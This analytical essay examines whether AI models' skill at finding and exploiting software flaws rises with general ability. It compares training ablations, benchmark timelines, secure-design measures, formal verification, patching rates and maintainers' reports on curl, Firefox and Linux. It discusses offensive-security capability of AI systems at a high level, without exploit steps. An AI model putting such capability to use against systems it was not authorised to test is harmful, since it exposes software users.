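Changing one part of a model's training can reveal more than a correlation, because it can show which skills change as a result. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. They attribute these skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at patching flaws.

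If they are right, hacking skill improved along with other abilities, and developers might not be able to make a model better at programming without also making it better at hacking. But they offer this explanation after the fact and did not test it by experiment. They report no comparison with a version of the model that improved in reasoning but not in code. "Not explicitly" also leaves room for much indirect practice, since a model that learns to fix bugs has to learn to recognise them. The improvements were also in code, reasoning and autonomy, which is narrower than improvement across all abilities.

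The Chinese company Moonshot came closer to an experiment when it removed cyberattack material from a model's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

The new model gained 48 percentage points on its predecessor, and would have gained 57.5 without the removal. About five sixths of the potential gain therefore did not depend on the removed material and presumably came from better programming and reasoning. The removal still doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Hacking skill seems to have a specialised part that a developer can remove and a larger part that comes with the model's other abilities.

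This evidence is also weaker than it looks. A single test with scores near the maximum may not show what the model lost on harder tasks. A filter can miss material, and descriptions of attacks overlap with ordinary bug reports and security advice that a developer would want to keep. We would also need the model's scores on other work before and after the removal to know how selective it was. If those scores fell by a similar amount, Moonshot would have made the model slightly worse in general instead of removing a separate skill.

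Developers can also train a model specially for hacking. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues used language models to turn published accounts of how people solved capture-the-flag puzzles into simulated hacking sessions, then trained open-weight models on them. The models' scores on three sets of puzzles rose by up to 13.1 percentage points. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

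Specialised practice can therefore make up for some of the difference in size. But the researchers began with models that could already program and follow instructions, so they did not produce a model that could hack without general ability. Solving puzzles with a hidden answer is also much easier than finding unknown flaws in a browser. The extra training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 is hard to interpret because it may have improved the model's programming as well as its hacking.

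Heavy training on code confounds all of these cases. Every leading developer does it, because programming is one of the most valuable things the models do and its results are easy to check. A model that has read and written enormous amounts of code will be good at finding mistakes in it. If code training also improves reasoning in other fields, as many developers believe, hacking skill and general ability will rise together even if neither depends on the other.

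Existing models can't settle whether hacking skill depends on general ability or only on programming, because none is very strong in law and science but ignorant of programming. A developer could test this by training several models of the same size on different mixtures of material. If hacking skill rose only with the share of code, it would be a branch of programming. If adding history and medicine also helped, that would be good evidence that it draws on something more general. Highly intelligent people who know no programming don't write many exploits, so it would be surprising if code training didn't matter.

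### Which skills arrived first

Machines can master a skill early if it needs little general ability. Chess is the standard example, since a machine beat the world champion in 1997, decades before any machine could hold a sensible conversation. If hacking were like chess, machines should have become expert hackers long before they could cope with unfamiliar problems.

ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar problems by putting them into small interactive games without instructions, where they have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), when the test came out, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. The zero-days that Mythos Preview found became public only weeks later.

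Almost anyone can learn a simple game by playing it, but very few people can break into a browser. On this evidence, a model can find and exploit flaws that experts missed for decades while it, or at least other models from around the same time, still can't do something that ordinary people find easy.

The lead did not last. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gave 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores came about seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement.

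A seven-month gap between fields is short compared with the decades in chess, and no longer than Mythos Preview's own lead over the hacking trend. If one unusually good model can arrive seven months early in its own field, a gap of that size between fields could depend on when companies released their models. A skill that needed almost no general ability would be unlikely to arrive so close to the others by chance.

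The length of the lead also depends on which achievement marks its start. If it started when Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite in 2024, the lead is about two years, but fuzzers were finding flaws decades earlier. Under a stricter standard, such as exploiting flaws in every major browser without human help, the lead started in April 2026.

Another problem with the comparison is that the scores come from different models. Those under 1% came from models that preceded Mythos Preview, which might have done better. The harness also affects the results. The adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, and Anthropic had built a harness for finding flaws before it announced the zero-days. A fair comparison would test the same model on both kinds of task, with an equally suitable harness for each.

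Results from the same model at about the same time avoid part of this difficulty. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. A few weeks earlier, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

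So GPT-6.2 Astra could complete a very hard hacking exercise but could not do ordinary research-office work to a professional standard. This supports the claim that machines reach expert level earlier in hacking than in some other skilled work. It is weaker evidence of how much general ability hacking takes, because Astra has more general ability than almost any other model. The two standards also differ, since a simulated network has a definite goal, while an employer judges whether work is good enough to use. Professional hackers also have to meet the second kind of standard when they agree with a client on what to test and explain what the results mean.

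## Finding flaws compared with fixing them and designing secure systems

Hacking can be compared only roughly with legal, scientific and office work because they differ in so many ways. Building software that nobody can hack is a closer comparison because it draws on the same knowledge of code. Barak and Kosoy's exchange left open whether building such software is harder than hacking. The usual argument that it is harder starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the designer has to exclude them all.

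### One flaw against all of them

Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, and each has a 99.9% chance of containing no flaw. If the parts are independent,

chance that the whole program is sound = 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 37%.

A team that gets 999 out of every 1,000 parts right will release a flawed program nearly two times in three if the program has 1,000 parts. With 10,000 parts, the chance of a flawless program falls to about 1 in 22,000. To get all the parts of a 1,000-part program right nine times in ten, the team would have to make mistakes about a tenth as often.

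An attacker succeeds more often than an equally skilled defender because the attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender must find them all. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side has a 20% chance of noticing each one. The attacker finds at least one flaw 89% of the time, while the defender finds all ten about once in 10 million attempts. The defender's lower success rate therefore doesn't show that defence takes more intelligence.

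Repeated attempts help the defender. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of finding each flaw, 21 attempts would find all ten about 91% of the time. In practice, some flaws are much harder to find than others, as Böhme and Falk's work on fuzzers showed, so finding the last few would take far longer.

The 37% figure depends on the parts being independent, but programmers copy code and repeat their mistakes. If the 1,000 parts were really ten pieces of code copied 100 times each, there would be only ten opportunities for a mistake and a 99% chance that the program was sound, but any mistake would appear in 100 places. AI models also repeat their mistakes. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research led by the US standards institute NIST, cites a test in which three versions of a program ran side by side. Versions written by language models gave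 only 43% of the benefit that three independent versions would have given.

The calculation also leaves out flaws caused by interactions between parts. In the OpenBSD flaw, a comparison that was safe under one condition became dangerous because a check was missing elsewhere. A program with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000 pairs that might interact badly, so 37% may be too optimistic.

But a single flaw doesn't always give an attacker what they want. If an attacker must get through two independent programs, each with a 63% chance of containing a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is only about 40%. A designer can therefore make a system safer by adding a barrier, without making any part of the system more reliable. A browser's sandbox works on this principle.

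### Removing a whole class of flaws

Designers also don't have to examine every part separately. The photograph viewer is vulnerable because C lets a program write past the end of the space reserved for a caption. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents this throughout ordinary code, even when the programmer is careless. An overlong caption might still stop the program, but it could not overwrite other memory. If three quarters of all flaws were memory errors, removing them would raise the chance of a sound program in the example from 37% to 78%.

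Google has tried this on a very large scale with Android, where memory errors fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues rate this evidence as strong because it comes from several years of real use, although Google did the measuring.

The share of memory errors is much more likely to have fallen because they became rarer than because other kinds of flaw became more common. If memory errors had stayed constant, other flaws would have had to increase more than twelvefold to bring the share down to 20%. However, the evidence mainly concerns new code, so it does not show that companies can cheaply convert their existing code.

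Other design measures limit what an attacker can reach. Chrome's Site Isolation runs different websites in separate processes, so a flaw exploited by one site is less likely to expose another's data. It covers 94 such bugs reported between 2014 and 2018, and reports of this kind fell from nine to two in six months. Researchers who removed unneeded parts of an operating system's kernel cut its attack surface, the code an attacker can reach, by 50% to 85%.

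None of these measures requires anyone to know where a particular flaw is. Inventing a memory-safe language took a lot of ingenuity, but programmers who use one don't have to repeat that work. Designing secure systems is therefore less hopeless than it looks from the 37% figure. Lbath and colleagues reviewed no studies that tested such measures against AI attackers, but neither a model nor a person can exploit a memory error that doesn't exist.

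### What Bun's port to Rust made safe

Companies have kept old code in unsafe languages largely because rewriting it costs so much. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case in which AI made this far cheaper. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mainly in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's developers kept finding memory errors even though they fuzzed it around the clock.

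In May 2026, Sumner used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code from Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. But the new version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms, and Anthropic's coding tool has run on it since June.

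The models had unusually good checks on their work. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, and because it was written in another language, it worked unchanged on the new version. Rust's compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude then divided among themselves. At least two other copies looked for faults in the code each copy wrote.

After the port, roughly four fifths of Bun's own code is memory-safe Rust. About a fifth of Bun was in C++, which the port did not replace. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was inside blocks that programmers had marked "unsafe", which allow operations whose safety the compiler can't check. These figures leave out several C and C++ libraries inside Bun, including the engine that runs JavaScript and so handles much of the untrusted code.

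A mistake inside an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses, so code outside these blocks is not necessarily safe. In one draft, Claude passed memory to a C library that would free it later, but the Rust code freed it too early. The compiler accepted the code, and another copy of Claude caught the error in review. Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the port before its release. The audit counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 of them with safe code. Its first recommendation was to correct functions that were presented as safe but could still cause memory errors.

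The port did make some old mistakes less dangerous. One error that Claude had carried over from the Zig code would have made the program write just past the end of a list, but in Rust the program stopped instead. Zig programs can do the same if developers turn on the necessary checks, but Bun had used them only on Windows. According to Sumner, the first Rust version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. The port also introduced 19 known bugs, mostly because similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages, but these have since been fixed.

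Bun shows that AI has made translation cheap when a good test suite exists. It is weaker evidence about redesign, because Sumner deliberately kept the program's architecture and asked for as few changes in behaviour as possible. In the research that Lbath and colleagues reviewed, models had translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust. Bun is more than a hundred times as large, but much of its unsafe code remains. Sumner expects the amount to fall as his team adapts the translation to Rust.

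AI has also helped with some limited redesign. Anthropic used Claude to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely. Lbath and colleagues found no evaluation in which agents worked out and enforced security boundaries across more than one component. That would be a better test of design, because setting such boundaries requires deciding which parts of a system should trust one another.

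### Security of new AI-written programs

A model that writes a new program usually has no earlier version to imitate and no test suite with a million checks. Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026) that software created by AI on request is generally full of vulnerabilities. He blamed both the models, which have learned from a lot of insecure code, and users who ask for programs without understanding security. This is an experienced observer's opinion rather than a measurement, and models have improved since.

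Some experimental evidence suggests that models add flaws by accident. In a 2025 study that Lbath and colleagues cite, language models were given ordinary bugs from a standard benchmark to repair, and a model working on its own introduced new vulnerabilities. Even a low rate of such mistakes would matter in a large program, as the calculation with 1,000 parts shows.

Ordinary tests are poor at catching these mistakes. If a model leaves out the ownership check on the invoice website, but every test has customers asking for their own invoices, the program passes them all. A developer who trains or selects models by such tests will reward programs that work, whether or not they are secure. Finding a vulnerability is a clear success, but ordinary tests don't show whether a new program has avoided one.

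Getting better at finding flaws can partly correct this. Schneier suggests that tools for finding vulnerabilities will make it easier to train models to write secure code. A developer could also use the same model to attack a program before releasing it. He thinks this could remove all the flaws that are easy to find, though not every flaw. Such an attack helps only if the model recognises the mistake, so it should work much better for the missing length check in the photograph viewer than for the missing ownership check on the invoice site.

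### How far patching lags behind discovery

Much existing software will never be rewritten, so its owners have to patch it. If an exploit stops working after a patch, that is useful evidence that the patch does something, but CSET points out that it doesn't prove the software is secure, because another input might still reach the flaw. CSET also considers it much harder for a model to change a large existing program than to write a small new one. Schneier doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching often requires broader testing and understanding.

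DARPA tested both finding and fixing flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Unlike DARPA's 2016 contest, it used real open-source projects, into which the organisers had inserted flaws. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. The systems therefore patched most, but not all, of what they found. Planted flaws may be simpler than natural ones, which is why Lbath and colleagues treat the contest as a benchmark.

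For their own comparison, Lbath and colleagues collected evidence from real software and rated it on a scale of autonomy from A0 to A5:

| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | contributes nothing |
| A1 | advises a person, who does the work |
| A2 | carries out steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
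| A4 | completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

A level counts only if most of the results are correct. The review calls a system expert if its results are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published an expert's rate. People may check the results afterwards without lowering the level. Systems reached A4 on these dates:

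| Accuracy at A4 | Discovery | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Most results correct | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Expert | August 2025 | September 2026 |

The June 2025 date for unaided discovery is based on XBOW, an AI agent that reported vulnerabilities to companies that pay for them. The companies judged 72% of 886 reports to be genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. Without this case, unaided discovery dates from August, and its lead over patching shrinks from four months to two. The October date for patching is based partly on CodeMender, a Google system that had by then contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects.

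The date for expert accuracy is 13 months later for patching flaws than for finding them. Lbath and colleagues think this is probably because people rarely report whether patches are correct. Patches that models wrote under closer human direction had already reached expert accuracy by mid-2025. So the dates are good evidence that unaided discovery came first, but not that expert patching took another year to develop.

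The September 2026 date depends on OpenAI's Defense Factory service, whose users rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. That figure may leave out incomplete fixes, because people usually undo a fix when it breaks something and may not notice one that blocks one route to a flaw but leaves another open. Human patches can be incomplete too. An earlier study of 4,080 security fixes found that about 7% did not completely remove the vulnerability.

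Cheap models do surprisingly well at patching known flaws. On one benchmark, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84%. Models have often differed far more at developing exploits. These results count against the idea that patching always needs more general ability than attacking, although a benchmark can accept an incomplete patch. Lbath and colleagues also cite a report in which the password company 1Password concluded that models' patches for complex new vulnerabilities often look like fixes but contain defects.

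People who call patching the harder task may also mean something broader than writing the patch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* quotes the company on "the relative ease of finding vulnerabilities compared with the difficulty of fixing them" and describes open-source maintainers as a major bottleneck. Many reported flaws remain unfixed, and the usual time from report to fix has hardly changed, but both depend on how much time people have as well as on how hard the patches are to write.

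### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

A patch removes a flaw that somebody has found, while formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a given kind. It does this with a machine-checked proof that the program meets a specification. For the photograph viewer, the specification might be that it never writes outside its reserved memory. A tester could try captions one at a time, but a proof can cover all lengths in two cases. If the stated length is at most 100, the caption fits, and if it is more than 100, the program rejects the file. A proof checker such as Lean then confirms that no case is missing.

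Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular program, but such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, which is less than two lines of verified C per person per working day.

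The seL4 proof guarantees that the C code meets the kernel's specification, which rules out crashes and memory errors like the one in the viewer. The proof assumes that some low-level code outside it is correct and that the hardware works as described, so Kosoy's objection about attacks on the hardware still applies.

AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed for formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. The project automatically converted existing fuzzing targets for 123 open-source libraries into specifications, and Claude then proved that the compiled programs could not crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and also rule out memory errors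 and failed internal checks for inputs of less than 64 MB.

A fuzzer could never try all those inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs are correspondingly long, totaling 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports an average of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. While constructing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them.

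Proof suits language models because a checker rejects any faulty proof a model invents and the model has to try again, so its mistakes waste time but do no other harm (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). A proof checker can also confirm that a program has no flaws of a given kind, whereas a crash detector can only confirm that a flaw exists. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, argues that security may then no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability.

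These guarantees apply only to particular entry points in a library, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A program can also give the wrong answer without crashing. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The proof did not cover the software that Lean programs rely on to run, and the fuzzer found a buffer overflow there. Lbath and colleagues note that verified systems have failed mostly where they connect to unverified code.

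Someone also has to write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling what a program should do becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but a 2025 benchmark supports their claim. Models did poorly when they had to produce the code, the specification and the proof together. That result may already be out of date. By October 2026, Claude had matched the Linux kernel's version of zlib to its published standard and had written an interpreter for part of Python for use with a verification tool. But in both cases, people had already described in detail what the software should do.

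### More general ability or a better check

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries appeared about six months after Mythos Preview's zero-days, and unaided patching came within months of unaided discovery. If secure design needed much more general ability than hacking, machines should have taken longer to do any part of it. These parts of defence have good automatic checks, as does the translation of Bun. Models have shown much less ability to invent security boundaries or write specifications from nothing, and there is no comparable check for that work. This pattern fits the idea that machines do better where their work can be checked automatically more than the idea that defence always takes more intelligence.

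But creating the check can be the hardest part of the design. People have to write the rule about reserved memory only once, whereas the rules about who may see an invoice differ between applications. To write them all down, a designer has to understand the business, its customers and perhaps the law.

Someone looking for logic flaws also has to work out these rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such flaws, and the simplest worked best. Still, the finder only has to guess one rule that the program breaks, while the designer has to get all the important rules right.

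Whether designing secure systems takes more general ability than finding flaws therefore seems to depend on the kind of flaw. Preventing memory errors mostly takes more work rather than more ability, and machines can now do much of that work. Preventing flaws that depend on what people intend probably takes more ability. Researchers could test this by giving models a complete set of rules for each of many applications, then comparing how well they find violations in existing code with how well they write new code without any. If the models did about equally well at both, most of the difficulty of design would lie in working out the rules.

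## Reports from software maintainers

Maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, judge reports about software that others depend on. Believing a false report wastes hours and may damage working code, while dismissing a true one leaves users exposed. A model's wrong answer on a benchmark has no such consequences. Maintainers' experience matters most for discovery, which benchmarks measure poorly.

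Maintainers can't offer a controlled comparison. One project gets a single scan from one model, while another uses a different tool for months. Hardly anyone repeats a search with a second model on the same budget. Programs also differ in size and in how thoroughly people have already searched them. Maintainers see only the flaws that somebody reports, so they don't know what every tool missed.

### curl before Mythos Preview

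curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. Its source code is about 176,000 lines of C.

In 2025, only about 5% of the security reports that curl received were valid, according to Lbath and colleagues. Many were what maintainers call "AI slop", reports from people who passed on whatever a chatbot produced. The project then closed its bug bounty, which AISLE says had paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries.

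The reports improved soon afterwards, around March 2026 according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025, and he rated their quality "way higher than ever before". In the autumn, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI had played some part in every report of the last few months and that invented flaws had practically disappeared. In August, however, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, told curl's mailing list that he had banned a researcher badly misled by his own AI.

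curl's developers were also scanning the code themselves. Over eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview therefore came to code that several AI systems had already searched, on top of years of fuzzing.

### One flaw from Mythos Preview

Stenberg received the model's first report on curl on 6 May, from a scan that somebody else with access had run for him. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". His security team spent some hours reviewing them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings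 as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were wrong.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools. But he acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find, and that curl is only one codebase.

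Epoch AI gives a different explanation, that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. If so, the scan shows how good those tools were but provides little evidence of Mythos Preview's ability.

Later searches make it unlikely that the earlier tools had left curl nearly clean. By late May, halfway to the June release, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. AISLE found six of the 18 vulnerabilities that curl published in June. One was the oldest issue ever reported in curl, according to AISLE, so it was presumably in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned. The project had expected to pass 30 published vulnerabilities by the middle of the year, and by November it had confirmed 81.

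So the scan missed many of the flaws. The model may have been unable to find them, or it may not have searched for long enough. Anthropic's researchers had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, while Stenberg described one initial scan and did not give the budget of the person who ran it. His result is good evidence that a single pass by Mythos Preview finds little new in a well-searched program, but weaker evidence about what the model can do with a larger effort.

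### AISLE's six vulnerabilities

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote publicly that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent him 29 reports. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), curl's team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

curl's own records support the claim. The advisory for one of the six, curl's *OpenSSL provider use-after-free* (2026), credits Fort and gives 24 August as the date of his report. The flaw is a memory error in which curl keeps using memory that it has already given up. It affected versions 8.14.0 to 8.21.0, and the code that Mythos Preview scanned in May was about to become version 8.21.0. The flaw was therefore there to find in May, when the model's report listed no memory errors at all.

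This supports Fort's view that the system around a model matters a great deal. But he does not say which models AISLE used, what the search cost, or what happened to the other 23 reports. The "zero" in his title also refers only to the August scans. Mythos Preview had found a flaw in curl in May.

By October, AISLE had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl within about a year, more than any other group or individual, as Stenberg confirms. Anthropic found the worst flaw in the October release. A member of its staff reported it on 15 September using OSS Scanner, the company's new service for open-source projects. Three weeks before that report, Mythos had found nothing more to report. The flaw was another memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although a crash was much more likely. Stenberg rated it as high severity,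 the first such flaw in curl since October 2023. AISLE would therefore rank first by number of flaws, and Anthropic by the severity of its worst one. If either reported no flaws, that would be poor evidence that the code was safe.

Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project confirmed in 2026. Most of the other 67 would not have set off a detector of memory errors, yet people using AI found many flaws of this kind. This seems to conflict with agents' poor results on logic flaws in web applications. One difference is that curl's intended behavior is unusually well documented, because it implements published internet protocols and its developers have described its functions in detail for decades. Stenberg notes that AI tools can spot code that contradicts a protocol's specification or the comment beside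 it. An agent searching curl can look up much of what the program should do, whereas on the invoice website it had to guess. Stenberg has not seen an AI report a wholly new kind of vulnerability.

### Firefox and the Linux kernel

Mozilla's experience with Firefox looks like the opposite of curl's. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of them. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had found 22. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although it found no new class of flaw. Mozilla had also seen AI reports from outsiders improve within a few months from "unwanted slop" to very good.

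Part of the contrast with curl comes from size. If Firefox has about a hundred times as much code, its 271 flaws amount to fewer than three per curl-sized portion. The rise from 22 to 271 also reflects more than the improvement in the model. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so some of the increase across Anthropic's partners may have come from searching harder. The older model might have found more flaws with the same effort.

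The maintainers of the Linux kernel describe a similar change. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer quoted by Willison (2026), says their private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. During 2025 this rose to perhaps ten a week, and the increase was all slop. From the start of 2026, five to ten reports arrived each day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases, also saw obviously wrong reports give way to real ones. He told Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in March that he could not explain why the change had happened when it did.

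Tarreau, Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg all place the improvement in reports in the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview. Most of the good reports must therefore have come from people using models that anyone could buy or download. Finding vulnerabilities well enough to satisfy expert maintainers evidently didn't require the most capable model, though it did require better models or harnesses than those of 2025, when people tried the same thing and mostly produced slop.

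Kernel maintainers also began to receive reports of the same bug from different people, which was new to them. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. But according to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers now often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that in May, Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the flood of reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed different people finding the same things with the same tools. The project now treats bugs found with AI as public from the start and, according to Tom's Hardware, requires each report to include a tested way to trigger the bug.

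If several strangers find the same flaw on the same day with the same tool, finding it probably took them little skill. The duplicates also suggest that people who share a tool tend to miss the same flaws. AISLE's success in curl fits this, because a differently built system found flaws that the others had missed. In reply to Stenberg's comparison, Kroah-Hartman said he was seeing the same in Linux.

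### Real findings and exaggerated severity

Individual projects report very different accuracy rates, from the 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. The largest body of results comes from Anthropic's searches of open-source software. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Mythos Preview. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* says that Anthropic reviewed some of these findings itself, and that the model had rated all of them high or critical. Reviewers judged 1,587 to be real but confirmed only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, as high or critical.

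By November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate findings from Mythos Preview and its other models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. That rate may not apply to the unreviewed findings. According to Help Net Security, the software supply-chain company Echo warned that the reviewed findings in the earlier results were probably not a random sample. If reviewers start with the most promising candidates, a larger share of the unreviewed ones will be mistaken.

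Anthropic also defines "confirmed" broadly, including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because outsiders can't normally reach the affected code. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slower one.

curl shows how much the definition matters. On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team found a genuine problem behind 41 of them, or 91%, but accepted only five as vulnerabilities, or 11%. They classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the four remaining reports, three described nothing wrong at all, and one had the issue backwards, so that its suggested fix would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% partly reflects its new policy. Stenberg judged the reports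 to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Mythos Preview made the same kind of mistake about severity. Echo examined 27 of its findings that had received CVE records, the entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers:

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
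| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and the model overstated the danger in 13 of those. In one case, it described a critical flaw that would let an attacker control other people's tasks in Temporal, a system for running automated jobs. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential and would have to know about a task to affect it.

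This looks inconsistent with the earlier finding that professional reviewers usually agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings. Both samples were small and neither was random, but the judges also differed: Anthropic had hired the professional reviewers, while Echo's comparison drew partly on maintainers, who know how people install and use their software. Source code seldom shows who holds a credential or which functions a company exposes to the internet. Rating flaws and finding logic flaws both require knowledge of circumstances outside the code, so models seem to have the same weakness in both tasks.

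### How many findings get fixed

A fix is stronger evidence than a reviewer's approval, because it shows that the maintainer thought the problem was worth changing the code. Lbath and colleagues collected the share of reports fixed in several programmes. Two of these, OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, rely on fuzzing and predate the use of AI to find bugs. Syzbot sends Linux developers the kernel bugs it finds.

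| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | all fixes by October 2026 |
| OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | fixes within 90 days |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% | all fixes by February 2026 |
| syzbot | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | fixes within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | all fixes by November 2026 |
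| XBOW, through bug bounties | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | all fixes by June 2025 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | all fixes by November 2026 |

The share of reports that get fixed depends on more than their accuracy, so Big Sleep's higher share does not make it nearly four times as accurate as Anthropic's models. Big Sleep sent only 87 reports, few enough for people to follow up each one, while Anthropic sent thousands to maintainers who were already overloaded. The programmes also searched different software, and their findings differed in severity. A maintainer with a long queue can reasonably leave a minor bug for later even when the report is correct. XBOW's share was low even though companies had judged most of its closed reports to be genuine.

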